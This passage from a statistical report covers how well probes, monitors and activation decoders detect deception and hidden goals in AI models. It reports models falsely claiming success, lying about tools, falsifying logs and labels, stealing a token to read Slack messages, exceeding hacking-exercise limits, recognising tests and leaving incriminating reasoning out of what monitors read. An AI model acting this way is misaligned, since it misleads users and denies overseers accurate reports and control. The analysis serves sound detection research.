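Agents create a further difficulty because a probe can check them many times during one task. For example, *AgentDecept* (October 2026) tested its falsification probe, which had an AUROC of 0.979, on 37 runs that contained a false report and 295 that didn't. The probe caught 21 of the 37 (56.8%) at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and seven (18.9%) at a threshold that flagged 1%.

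Because one rate counts runs and the other counts turns, dividing 56.8% by 2% doesn't give a likelihood ratio. A single false alarm is enough to flag a run, so if the false-positive rate per turn is f and a run has T turns, and if false alarms on different turns are independent, then

false-positive rate per run = 1 − (1 − f)^T

The runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns. With f at 2%, the formula puts the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest run of that length at 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The likelihood ratio of a flagged run would then be 0.568/0.28, or about 2, whereas a careless reading of the published figures would give 28. *AgentDecept* allowed up to 60 turns, and an honest run that long would have a 70% chance of a false alarm. Keeping that chance at 1% for a 16-turn run would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% per turn.

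But false alarms are probably not independent. Something odd about a task, such as a broken file that the agent keeps mentioning, could set off the probe on several turns of the same run. If the false alarms were concentrated in as few runs as possible, only 2% of honest runs would contain one. *AgentDecept* doesn't report the actual false-positive rate for whole runs.

If the AUROC compares whole runs, we can use it to limit the share of honest runs that the probe flags at the 2% threshold. (It probably does, because *AgentDecept* scores each run by its highest-scoring token.) An AUROC of 0.979 means that 2.1% of the pairs of one deceptive run and one honest run are in the wrong order. With 37 deceptive runs and 295 honest runs, there are 10,915 pairs, so about 229 are in the wrong order. At the 2% threshold, the probe misses 16 deceptive runs. Every honest run that it flags must score higher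 than all 16, which puts 16 pairs in the wrong order. The probe can therefore flag at most 14 honest runs (229/16), or 4.7%.

| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged, if turns are independent | Likelihood ratio | Most honest runs flagged, given the AUROC | Lowest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% | 1.3 | 2.4% | 8 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% | 2.1 | 4.7% | 12 |
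| 5% | 100% | 56% | 1.8 | no limit | not known |

The 28% figure is therefore best read as a warning about what the published units allow. The likelihood ratio of a flagged run is more likely to be 12 or above than 2. The method also gives no limit at the 5% threshold, where the probe misses nothing. Readers shouldn't have to reconstruct such an important number. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 56.8% figure is wide, from about 41% to 71%.

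False reports were the easiest form of deception to detect. A detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and flagged 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% threshold.

All these rates come from the activations of a second model, GLM, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, not from Gemini's own activations. A transcript contains both the tool's error message and Gemini's claim of success, so GLM's activations could reflect a contradiction that a careful human reader would also notice. The natural comparison is with a language model asked to judge the transcript directly. A probe on the deceiver's own activations might do better or worse.

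### How many honest cases does a low error rate need?

If a probe flags none of the honest cases in a test, its false-positive rate is probably low but could still be above zero. The more honest cases the test includes, the lower the estimate of that rate it justifies.

If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

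(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − f) ≈ −f for small f, we get a 95% upper bound of f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. A test with no false alarms therefore needs about 300 honest cases to show that the rate is below 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would then take about 4,700 cases.

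Most tests of deception probes are too small to support claims like these. Apollo's released data include 84 honest dialogues for role-play and 80 for insider trading, so even zero false positives in either setting would only show that the false-positive rate there is below about 4%. *AgentDecept*'s 295 honest runs could at best show a rate below about 1% per run. Those runs contain several thousand turns, but the number of turns can't be used as the sample size because turns from the same run are not independent.

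If researchers set the threshold so that 1% of 200 honest answers exceed it, its position depends on the two or three highest-scoring answers. The true false positive rate could easily be three times higher or lower than 1%. Once they have fixed the threshold, they need new honest answers to measure the rate.

The bound also holds only if the test cases were labelled correctly, and only for cases like them. Three thousand pieces of ordinary chat without a false alarm can't show how often the probe would flag honest novelists, actors or company spokespeople.

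### Probes on real traffic

Companies run probes at alarm rates much lower than 1%, but to detect misuse rather than beliefs or lies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations to detect attempts to extract dangerous information. The researchers set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe was almost as hard to get past as a separate classifier built from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

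The researchers chose the 0.1% as a setting rather than measuring it as an error rate in use. It is an activation frequency that counts every refusal, including any that were justified, so the false-positive rate on WildChat can't be much higher than 0.1% and may be lower. Today's users, however, might behave differently from those in WildChat.

Google's probes for Gemini are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the researchers gave false alarms the most weight when choosing thresholds, because harmful requests closely resemble the everyday work of security staff and programmers. Length caused problems here too, as one common type of probe, trained on short prompts, raised too many false alarms on long ones. The researchers had to design new types to fix this. They also tried letting the probe decide clear cases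 and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination appeared to make fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Misuse probes are easier to test than deception probes. A reviewer can usually tell from the text whether someone is asking for help with an attack, so labels are easier to check, and real traffic supplies as many harmless examples as the 3/n rule requires. A deception probe held to the same alarm rate of 0.1% would lose some sensitivity. If honest traffic scored like the honest responses in Apollo's tests, the binormal model predicts that the probe would catch about 90% of deceptive responses where its AUROC was 0.999, and about 27% where it was 0.96.

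## How common are deceptive states and hidden goals in AI systems?

The probability that a flagged response is actually deceptive depends on how common deception is. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that catches 90% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be wrong in more than nine out of ten flags.

"How common" can mean two things here. It can mean the share of responses, conversations or tasks in which a model misleads someone, which researchers can in principle count. It can also mean the probability that a particular model has a hidden goal, which is a lasting disposition rather than an event.

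That probability can't readily be estimated from a frequency. If a million people use the same version of a chatbot, they are all talking to copies with identical weights (the numbers set by training), so if one copy has a hidden goal, they all do. Their conversations provide a large sample of episodes from only one model.

We also can't infer much about whether a model has a hidden goal from how often it deceives users. A model may often claim to have run a test that it skipped because training rewarded reports of success, even if it has no hidden goal. And a hidden goal might lead a model to deceive users in only one conversation in ten million.

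### Counting deception in ordinary use

OpenAI has published several counts of deceptive episodes. One is in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. An automated monitor read the written reasoning behind a large set of responses that OpenAI had chosen to represent real use. It flagged as deceptive about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking.

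OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition is much broader than strategic deception, because the model need not intend to mislead. Some flagged cases were minor, such as those where the model left out sources that its instructions required, often because there were no relevant sources to cite.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 1.6% for a later model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. This figure also comes from monitors that read the model's reasoning, applied to traffic from A/B tests that gave some users the model before its release.

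Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, broke the total down by type in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). GPT-5 Thinking acted as the judge and looked for each type of deception in the last response of each sampled ChatGPT conversation. These are the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Type of deception | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 268 | 322 |
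| Misrepresenting how much work it completed | 256 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 207 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 35 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 35 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |
| Other | 45 | 18 |
| Total | 954 | 1,131 |

The judge found deception in at most about 0.95% of GPT-5.2's responses. That figure is the sum across types of deception, so the true share is lower if some responses fall under more than one type. The system card's figure for the same model was 1.6%. The two counts may have covered different types of deception, and they used different samples. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business customers and conversations with attached files. So two counts of one model by one company can differ by a factor of nearly two, depending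 on what the researchers include.

The rates also change over time, so a base rate measured in March could be quite inaccurate by June. The rate of lying about tools tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more over the months one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

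For coding agents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader count that includes harmful actions as well as deception. The researchers took 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each while another model simulated the replies from software tools. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating success, in 13.62% of the tasks. It raised 34 flags (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The measured rate of misbehaviour therefore differs by a factor of about 200, depending on how bad the behaviour must be to count.

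### Correcting for the monitor's errors

All these figures are shares of responses that a monitor or judge flagged. A monitor misses some deception and flags some honest responses, so the flagged share can be higher or lower than the true rate.

Let g be the flagged share. With p, s and f as before, g = ps + (1 − p)f, and solving for the base rate gives

p = (g − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.2% of responses. The estimated base rate is (1.2% − 1%)/(95% − 1%), or about 0.2%, and about five out of six flags are false alarms.

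The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in f matters a great deal. If the false-positive rate is really 0.8%, the estimate doubles to about 0.4%. If it is 1.2%, the estimate is zero, and false alarms explain every flag. (A false-positive rate above 1.2% would make the estimate negative. As long as the detector flags deceptive responses more often than honest ones, f can't be higher than g, so a negative answer means that somebody measured f on the wrong kind of case.)

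Collecting more traffic doesn't solve this, because with a million responses the flagged share is already accurate to about 0.02 percentage points. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 responses correctly labeled as honest, and getting to within 0.02 points takes almost a million.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5 monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If both figures hold in real traffic, 81% of the flags are correct, and those correct flags cover 84% of all the deception. The true rate of deception for gpt-5-thinking would then be its 2.1% flag rate × 0.81/0.84, or about 2.0%, because the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out.

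But precision depends on the base rate, and OpenAI doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in its internal set. If half were deceptive, a precision of 81% implies a false-positive rate of about 20%. The monitor can't have had that rate in real traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. Either far fewer than half of the conversations in the internal set were deceptive, or its honest ones were much easier to mistake for deception than ordinary ones are. Either way, the precision in real traffic could be quite different from 81%.

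The sensitivity and the flagged shares are still enough to work out a range. This table assumes that the sensitivity of 84% holds in real traffic and that the monitor works equally well on both models:

| False-positive rate in traffic | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | Share of gpt-5-thinking's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 77% |
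| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 5% |

The rate for gpt-5-thinking could be anywhere from 0% to 2.5%. We can be more confident that it is lower than o3's, because o3's rate is at least 3.3% whatever the false-positive rate.

That comparison assumes the monitor catches the same share of each model's misbehaviour, but it may catch less of Astra's. On the same 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitor reads. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. This probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since the monitor also checks the models'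 actions. In one flagged case, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. But it is a serious problem for counting subtler misbehaviour, where only the reasoning would reveal the intent.

### One model, several base rates

Developers also test models in situations that invite deception. For GPT-5, OpenAI used coding tasks that were impossible to complete, questions that required a browsing tool that didn't work, and questions about images that weren't there:

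| Setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |

Rates measured under pressure can't be scaled down to estimate the rate in ordinary use. Deception about missing images fell almost tenfold from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, while the share of ordinary responses that were flagged fell a little more than twofold. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks like the missing-image ones, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

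Models can also recognise many tests as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test as evaluations, but only about 5% of the real conversations. A model that can tell the difference might behave better during tests, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

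Small changes to a test can change the rate as much as switching models does. In one scenario from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified a log 3.4% of the time when the prompt said "Your goal is X", and 21% of the time when the prompt added that nothing else mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it could attack outside software projects, including by inventing identities to deceive their developers. According to OpenAI, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

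Differences between models are just as large. *AgentDecept* put nine models under pressures such as a corrupted file or a conflicting order from a superior. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 114 of 459 runs (25%), and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the runs, including its own, 16% of which it classified as deceptive. It classified 7 of 405 GPT-6 Astra runs as deceptive (1.7%) but reached no firm verdict on another 72. If all 72 were deceptive, Astra's rate would be about 17%.

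The base rate affects how likely a single flag is to be correct. Suppose someone applies the imaginary decoder (95% sensitivity, 1% false positives) to gpt-5-thinking. At the 2.1% base rate from ordinary conversations, 67% of the decoder's flags would be correct, compared with 95% at the 17% base rate from impossible coding tasks. If the decoder looked only for false claims of working in the background, which GPT-5.4 makes in 8 of every 100,000 responses, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

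Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A flagged response belongs to many classes, such as everything the model writes, everything it writes about code, and everything it writes after a tool fails, and each class has its own base rate. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that shares the features likely to affect deception and still has enough cases to estimate a rate. If a tool had failed just before the flagged response, the tests with broken tools are a closer match than all of ChatGPT's traffic, though the rate in those tests is probably too high because OpenAI chose them to elicit deception.

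The National Research Council faced the same problem in estimating how common spies are. It suggested starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, adding an estimate of how many others were caught in secret or never caught, and dividing by the number of people with access to critical information. It expected the rate to differ between agencies and over time.

The guess about uncaught spies can easily dominate the result. If three million people had access over those years (an invented figure), the known spies alone would give a base rate of about one in 22,000. Nine uncaught spies for every known one would raise it to about one in 2,200. The Council therefore recommended varying the uncertain inputs over a reasonable range and checking whether the decision changes. It preferred this to calculating confidence intervals because most of the uncertainty comes from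 assumptions and judgment rather than statistical noise.

### How probable is a hidden goal?

Researchers have no list of models that acquired a hidden goal by accident, such as the Council had for confirmed spies, so the published probabilities rest on arguments about how training works.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. The estimate applies to future models that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. His main argument was that a very wide variety of goals would give a model reason to perform well in training, so training might easily arrive at one of them. He also gave reasons why scheming might be less likely. For example, a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how to appear well behaved,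 and training might select against models that spend effort on it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued for a far lower figure, perhaps 0.1% or less, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They objected to judging how likely scheming is by counting the possible goals that would lead to it. By the same reasoning, neural networks should memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more possible networks do that than generalise correctly. In practice they generalise well, so counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces.

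Their objection weakens one argument for expecting scheming, but it doesn't by itself establish a figure as low as 0.1%. Training might still favour scheming for other reasons, for example because it rewards models for appearing to behave well. Neither estimate is a base rate for hidden goals in general, because both cover only scheming that nobody intended. They leave out, for example, a model that someone has secretly trained to promote a shoe company.

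Such priors are arguably arbitrary. The two estimates differ by a factor of 250, and no count of past cases can show which is closer to the truth. An investigator who wants a particular conclusion can also choose the prior that leads to it.

One reply is that an investigator doesn't have to choose. She can report what the evidence implies for a range of priors, much as the Council recommended for espionage. A flag from Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a likelihood ratio of about 31 (94% to 3%). If a flag on a new model had the same ratio, the result would be:

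| Prior probability of the hidden goal | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 91% |

This leaves the disagreement unresolved but shows how much it affects the conclusion. After the flag, someone with a prior of 0.1% should still think the model probably has no hidden goal, while someone with a prior of 25% should think it probably has one. The investigator could also report only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors, but, as in neuroimaging, that doesn't settle what to believe about the case.

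The likelihood ratio may be less certain than the prior. The 94% and the 3% are shares of denials, all of which came from two models. They show that the probe could separate one lying model from one honest model, but not how often it would flag other honest models. Asking a new model the same question 1,000 times doesn't help much either, because whatever causes one false alarm in that model may cause hundreds. To show that the probe flags fewer than 1% of honest models, researchers would have to test about 300 independently trained honest models without a false alarm.

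A model's ordinary behaviour may narrow the range of priors. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor had a separate severity level for actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan, and it flagged none of Astra's 54,218 tasks at that level. If a hidden goal were visible in the model's actions in one task in 10,000, and the monitor flagged half of those tasks at this level, we would expect about 2.7 flags, and the chance of seeing none would be about 7%. If false alarms at this level are also negligible, a 25% prior probability that Astra has such a goal falls to about 2%.

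But suppose Astra would act on the goal in only one task in ten million. Then the simulation would almost certainly have produced no flags whether or not Astra had the goal, so the probability stays at 25%. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that rare (the chance that it occurs even once is about 10%). A clean record is therefore good evidence against goals that affect a model's everyday work, but it barely changes the probability of a goal that the model acts on only in rare circumstances.

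This evidence is weaker still if the model can tell when someone is testing it, because a model with a goal to hide would have most reason to behave well then. In Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, in 41% of samples at Astra's second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, its written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

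## What happens when investigators search many regions, features or models?

When a model's behaviour shows no sign of a hidden goal, an investigator can look for signs inside the model. She usually doesn't know where they would be, so she may check every layer, thousands of features or a whole family of models. Each check can produce a false alarm.

The formula for false alarms over the turns of an agent's run works for any search. If there is nothing to find in any of m places, each check has a false-positive rate f and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

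1 − (1 − f)^m

With f at 0.1%, the chance is 1% for 10 places, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For 10,000 places it is 99.995%, and the average number of false alarms is 10,000 × 0.001, or ten. (The average is ten even if the errors aren't independent. They may just come in clumps.)

### What a correction does

Statisticians usually report each test's result as a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 features below 5%, an investigator accepts only p-values below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005.

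The correction costs sensitivity. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 features tracks a hidden goal, and its score lies on average four standard deviations above what chance produces. Under the binormal model, the options compare like this:

| Procedure | Chance of finding the real feature | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 0.1%, no correction | 82% | 10 | 8% |
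| Bonferroni | 34% | 0.05 | 87% |
| Flag at 0.1%, then again at 0.1% on new transcripts | 67% | 0.01 | 99% |

The procedure in the last row needs twice as much data. A single Bonferroni test on both sets of transcripts combined would find the real feature 89% of the time, but keeping the sets separate lets the investigator explore the first one however she likes.

The 8% in the top row also follows from Bayes' theorem. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.001, or about 820, which would be very strong evidence about a feature the investigator had named in advance. But searching widely means working at a low base rate. If she knows only that one feature in 10,000 is the right one, each has prior odds of 1 to 9,999, and a flag raises those odds to about 1 to 12.

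A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. The usual method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is below k × 0.05/10,000, and accepts every result up to that rank. It hardly differs from Bonferroni if only one feature is real, but if many are, the threshold for those ranked later is much looser.

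### A salmon in a scanner

In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports that they compared scans taken during the photographs with scans taken during rest, looking for groups of at least three voxels with p below 0.001. They found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

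A typical scan contains 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel in the salmon passed, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%. The salmon result therefore discredits uncorrected searches, not fMRI itself. Such searches were common. In 2008, 26% of the relevant papers in the journal NeuroImage reported uncorrected results, and at one conference session only 9 of 42 posters used a correction.

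Corrections for multiple comparisons can also fail. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran three million analyses that treated scans of resting people as if they had been doing a task, so any group activation they found was false. They set three standard software packages to allow a false positive in 5% of analyses. Tests of single voxels stayed within that limit, but tests of clusters (groups of neighbouring active voxels) exceeded it.

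Press coverage focused on a false-positive rate of 70%. BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable* explains that few studies use the settings that produced it, and that 10% to 20% was more typical for the common test of which regions a task activates. The highest rate came from an informal rule that accepted clusters of at least 80 cubic millimetres with p below 0.001. The salmon's cluster would have narrowly passed this rule, which, according to a summary from Stanford, gave false positives in up to 90% of analyses.

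Cluster tests have to assume how similar neighbouring voxels are, because smoother noise forms bigger clusters. *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2018) explains that the software assumed this similarity fades quickly with distance and is the same across the brain, but real scans violate both assumptions. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the tests fail only when researchers use a lenient threshold to decide which voxels can join a cluster. The false-positive rate was most inflated at lenient thresholds, but the Stanford summary describes the inflation as serious at stricter thresholds too.

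Eklund and colleagues also wrote that their results called into question "some 40,000 fMRI studies", but they withdrew that figure in *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016). Nichols later estimated that roughly 3,500 studies were affected, as Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump* reports. A 70% chance of at least one false positive in a study does not mean that 70% of positives are false, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out. If false clusters occur independently, a 70% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of 1.2 per study. If a study also reported ten real clusters, about 11% of its reported clusters would then be false.

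### Probing a network that has learned nothing

The AI equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested a randomized version of BERT, an early language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected), and a probe predicted this better than chance.

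Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, but the probe still succeeds because the random network passes along information about its input. Reviews that contain "terrible" produce different activations from reviews that don't, whatever the weights are.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the results. If T is the real network's score and B the number of copies,

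p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT classified reviews better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised copies of the network. For grammatical categories, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probe gives no evidence that training put it there. In the last layers of another model, a probe for latitude and longitude clearly outperformed probes on randomised copies of that model.

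The test needs its own correction when researchers search across layers. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.4%, which no result could reach. Researchers would need at least 239 copies, or they could compare the best layer of the real network with the best layer of each copy.

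Comparing a deception probe with probes trained on random copies of the network would be an easy and useful check. If the deceptive training examples contain the instruction to lie, a probe might separate them from the honest ones even in a random network. But this is only a minimal test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A trained network can represent fiction, secrecy or disobedience, and a probe that detects one of these instead of deception will still beat every random copy.

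### A feature labelled "deception"

Auditors often search a model's features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or, often, another language model labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. An auditor can then search the labels for "deception" and check whether any matching feature is active in a suspicious transcript.

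Suppose the search returns 40 features, each active in 2% of honest transcripts. If they are independent, at least one will be active in 55% of honest transcripts. The auditor can correct for the number of features, but that won't fix a bad label. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to crime novels or warnings about scams, and because that response isn't due to chance, it will recur on new data. To check the label, she has to measure how often the feature is active in honest transcripts on the same subject. A convincing label isn't enough, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found apparently interpretable features even in randomly initialised networks.

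Searching many models raises the same problem. If a decoder wrongly flags 1% of honest models, a company that screens 300 honest models has a 95% chance of at least one false flag. An investigator can also search for a clean result by repeating a test. After the scan that classified Semrau as "being deceptive", Laken scanned him again and relied on the new verdict. If a test catches 80% of liars and its errors are independent, a liar who takes it twice has a 36% chance of being cleared at least once.

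### When the decoder answers in sentences

Some newer decoders produce text instead of a score. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which researchers insert into its prompt at placeholder positions. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether four oracles could name a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. Their accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful signal of whether they were right, and one oracle's was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one.

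Oracles did worse when researchers removed the clues in nearby text. The post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing some information. The oracle received activations from the same neutral phrases in both, such as "That means we only need to". It reported that information was missing 59% of the time when nothing was missing. Its answers for complete and incomplete problems matched in 53 of 54 cases, so the likelihood ratio of its report was almost exactly 1. In a separate set of 77 questions about a model's reasoning, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic, which makes them hard to count as right or wrong.

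The training data may be part of the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that many training questions can't be answered from the activations, which rewards guessing. Better questions helped modestly. *When activation oracles learn not to read* also describes oracles that failed to name a concept that a linear probe could still find inside them. The oracles were usually confident when they failed.

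Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without being given a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and another copy computes an approximation of the activation from that text alone. The two are trained together to make the approximation close. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked the verbalizer's claims about the text that Claude Opus 4.6 was reading. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about themes held up, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details did.

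The same post describes autoencoders trained on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, where only 7.6% of the claims held up. When training started from deliberately false descriptions, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well (68% of the variance, compared with 70%), though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The small model and dataset may exaggerate the problem, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove the text is true.

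All these checks concern claims about the input, which a reader can verify. Nobody has a comparable error rate for the claims an auditor cares about, which concern what the model is thinking.

### Why free text has no single false-positive rate

When a decoder produces text, there is no score to compare with a threshold, so investigators must decide which statements count as positive results, and each choice has its own error rate. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a decoder to a set of fine-tuned models, each with one correct word to find. Most wrong words appeared rarely, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was wrong. A mention of "book" therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5, while a mention of a rarer word from the same decoder could be strong evidence.

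The rate also depends on how many tokens the auditor decodes. To detect whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Decoding 500 tokens instead of 50 would presumably raise the rate. The researchers call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and say the measure should be used only for comparisons. But the measure rose and fell as expected when they shifted the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, which is good evidence that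 it tracks something relevant.

The problem is worst when an auditor reads the descriptions before deciding what counts as suspicious. She could count "deception", "a trick", "hiding" and "the user won't notice", and nobody can know how many other phrases she would also have counted. Even a relevant phrase needs interpreting. In one test, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the reported number, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

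An auditor can test an oracle's free-text answers like the output of an ordinary decoder by fixing the question, the tokens and the grading rule in advance, then running the whole procedure on honest cases. Restricting the answers also helps. Torrielli and colleagues found that scoring a list of 20 candidate words was more accurate than free text for every oracle, and more than twice as accurate for some. The auditor should also run the oracle without activations. On politically sensitive topics, one oracle sometimes revealed more censored information without activations than with them, so its answers had come from its own knowledge.

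### When do two positive results count twice?

Investigators who distrust one decoder may try another. If both flag a case, the combined likelihood ratio is the chance that both flag a case with the target state, divided by the chance that both flag a case without it. This equals the product of the two separate ratios if the decoders' results are independent given the state. If the target state is deception, for example, independence means that a false alarm from one decoder on an honest case does not change the chance of a false alarm from the other, and that a detection by one on a deceptive case does not change the chance of a detection by the other.

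Take two detectors that each catch 80% of deceptive cases and flag 4% of honest ones, so that each has a ratio of 20. The last column starts from a prior of 1%:

| How the detectors err | Both flag a deceptive case | Both flag an honest case | Combined ratio | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 0.16% | 400 | 80% |
| One in five false alarms is shared | 64% | 0.8% | 80 | 45% |
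| Always together | 80% | 4% | 20 | 17% |

If the detectors always err together, the second flag adds nothing. Even a modest overlap in false alarms removes most of the benefit. By the 3/n rule, investigators would need about 1,900 honest cases with no joint false alarms to show that the joint false-alarm rate is as low as 0.16%.

The combined ratio must also include the negative results. A negative result from one of these detectors has a ratio of 0.20/0.96, or about 0.21. If an investigator runs ten independent detectors and two of them flag the model, the combined ratio is 400 × 0.21⁸, or about 0.001, which is strong evidence of honesty. An investigator who counted only the two flags would report a ratio of 400. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the related concern that when AI agents do safety research, individually correct results could add up to an overconfident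 assessment.

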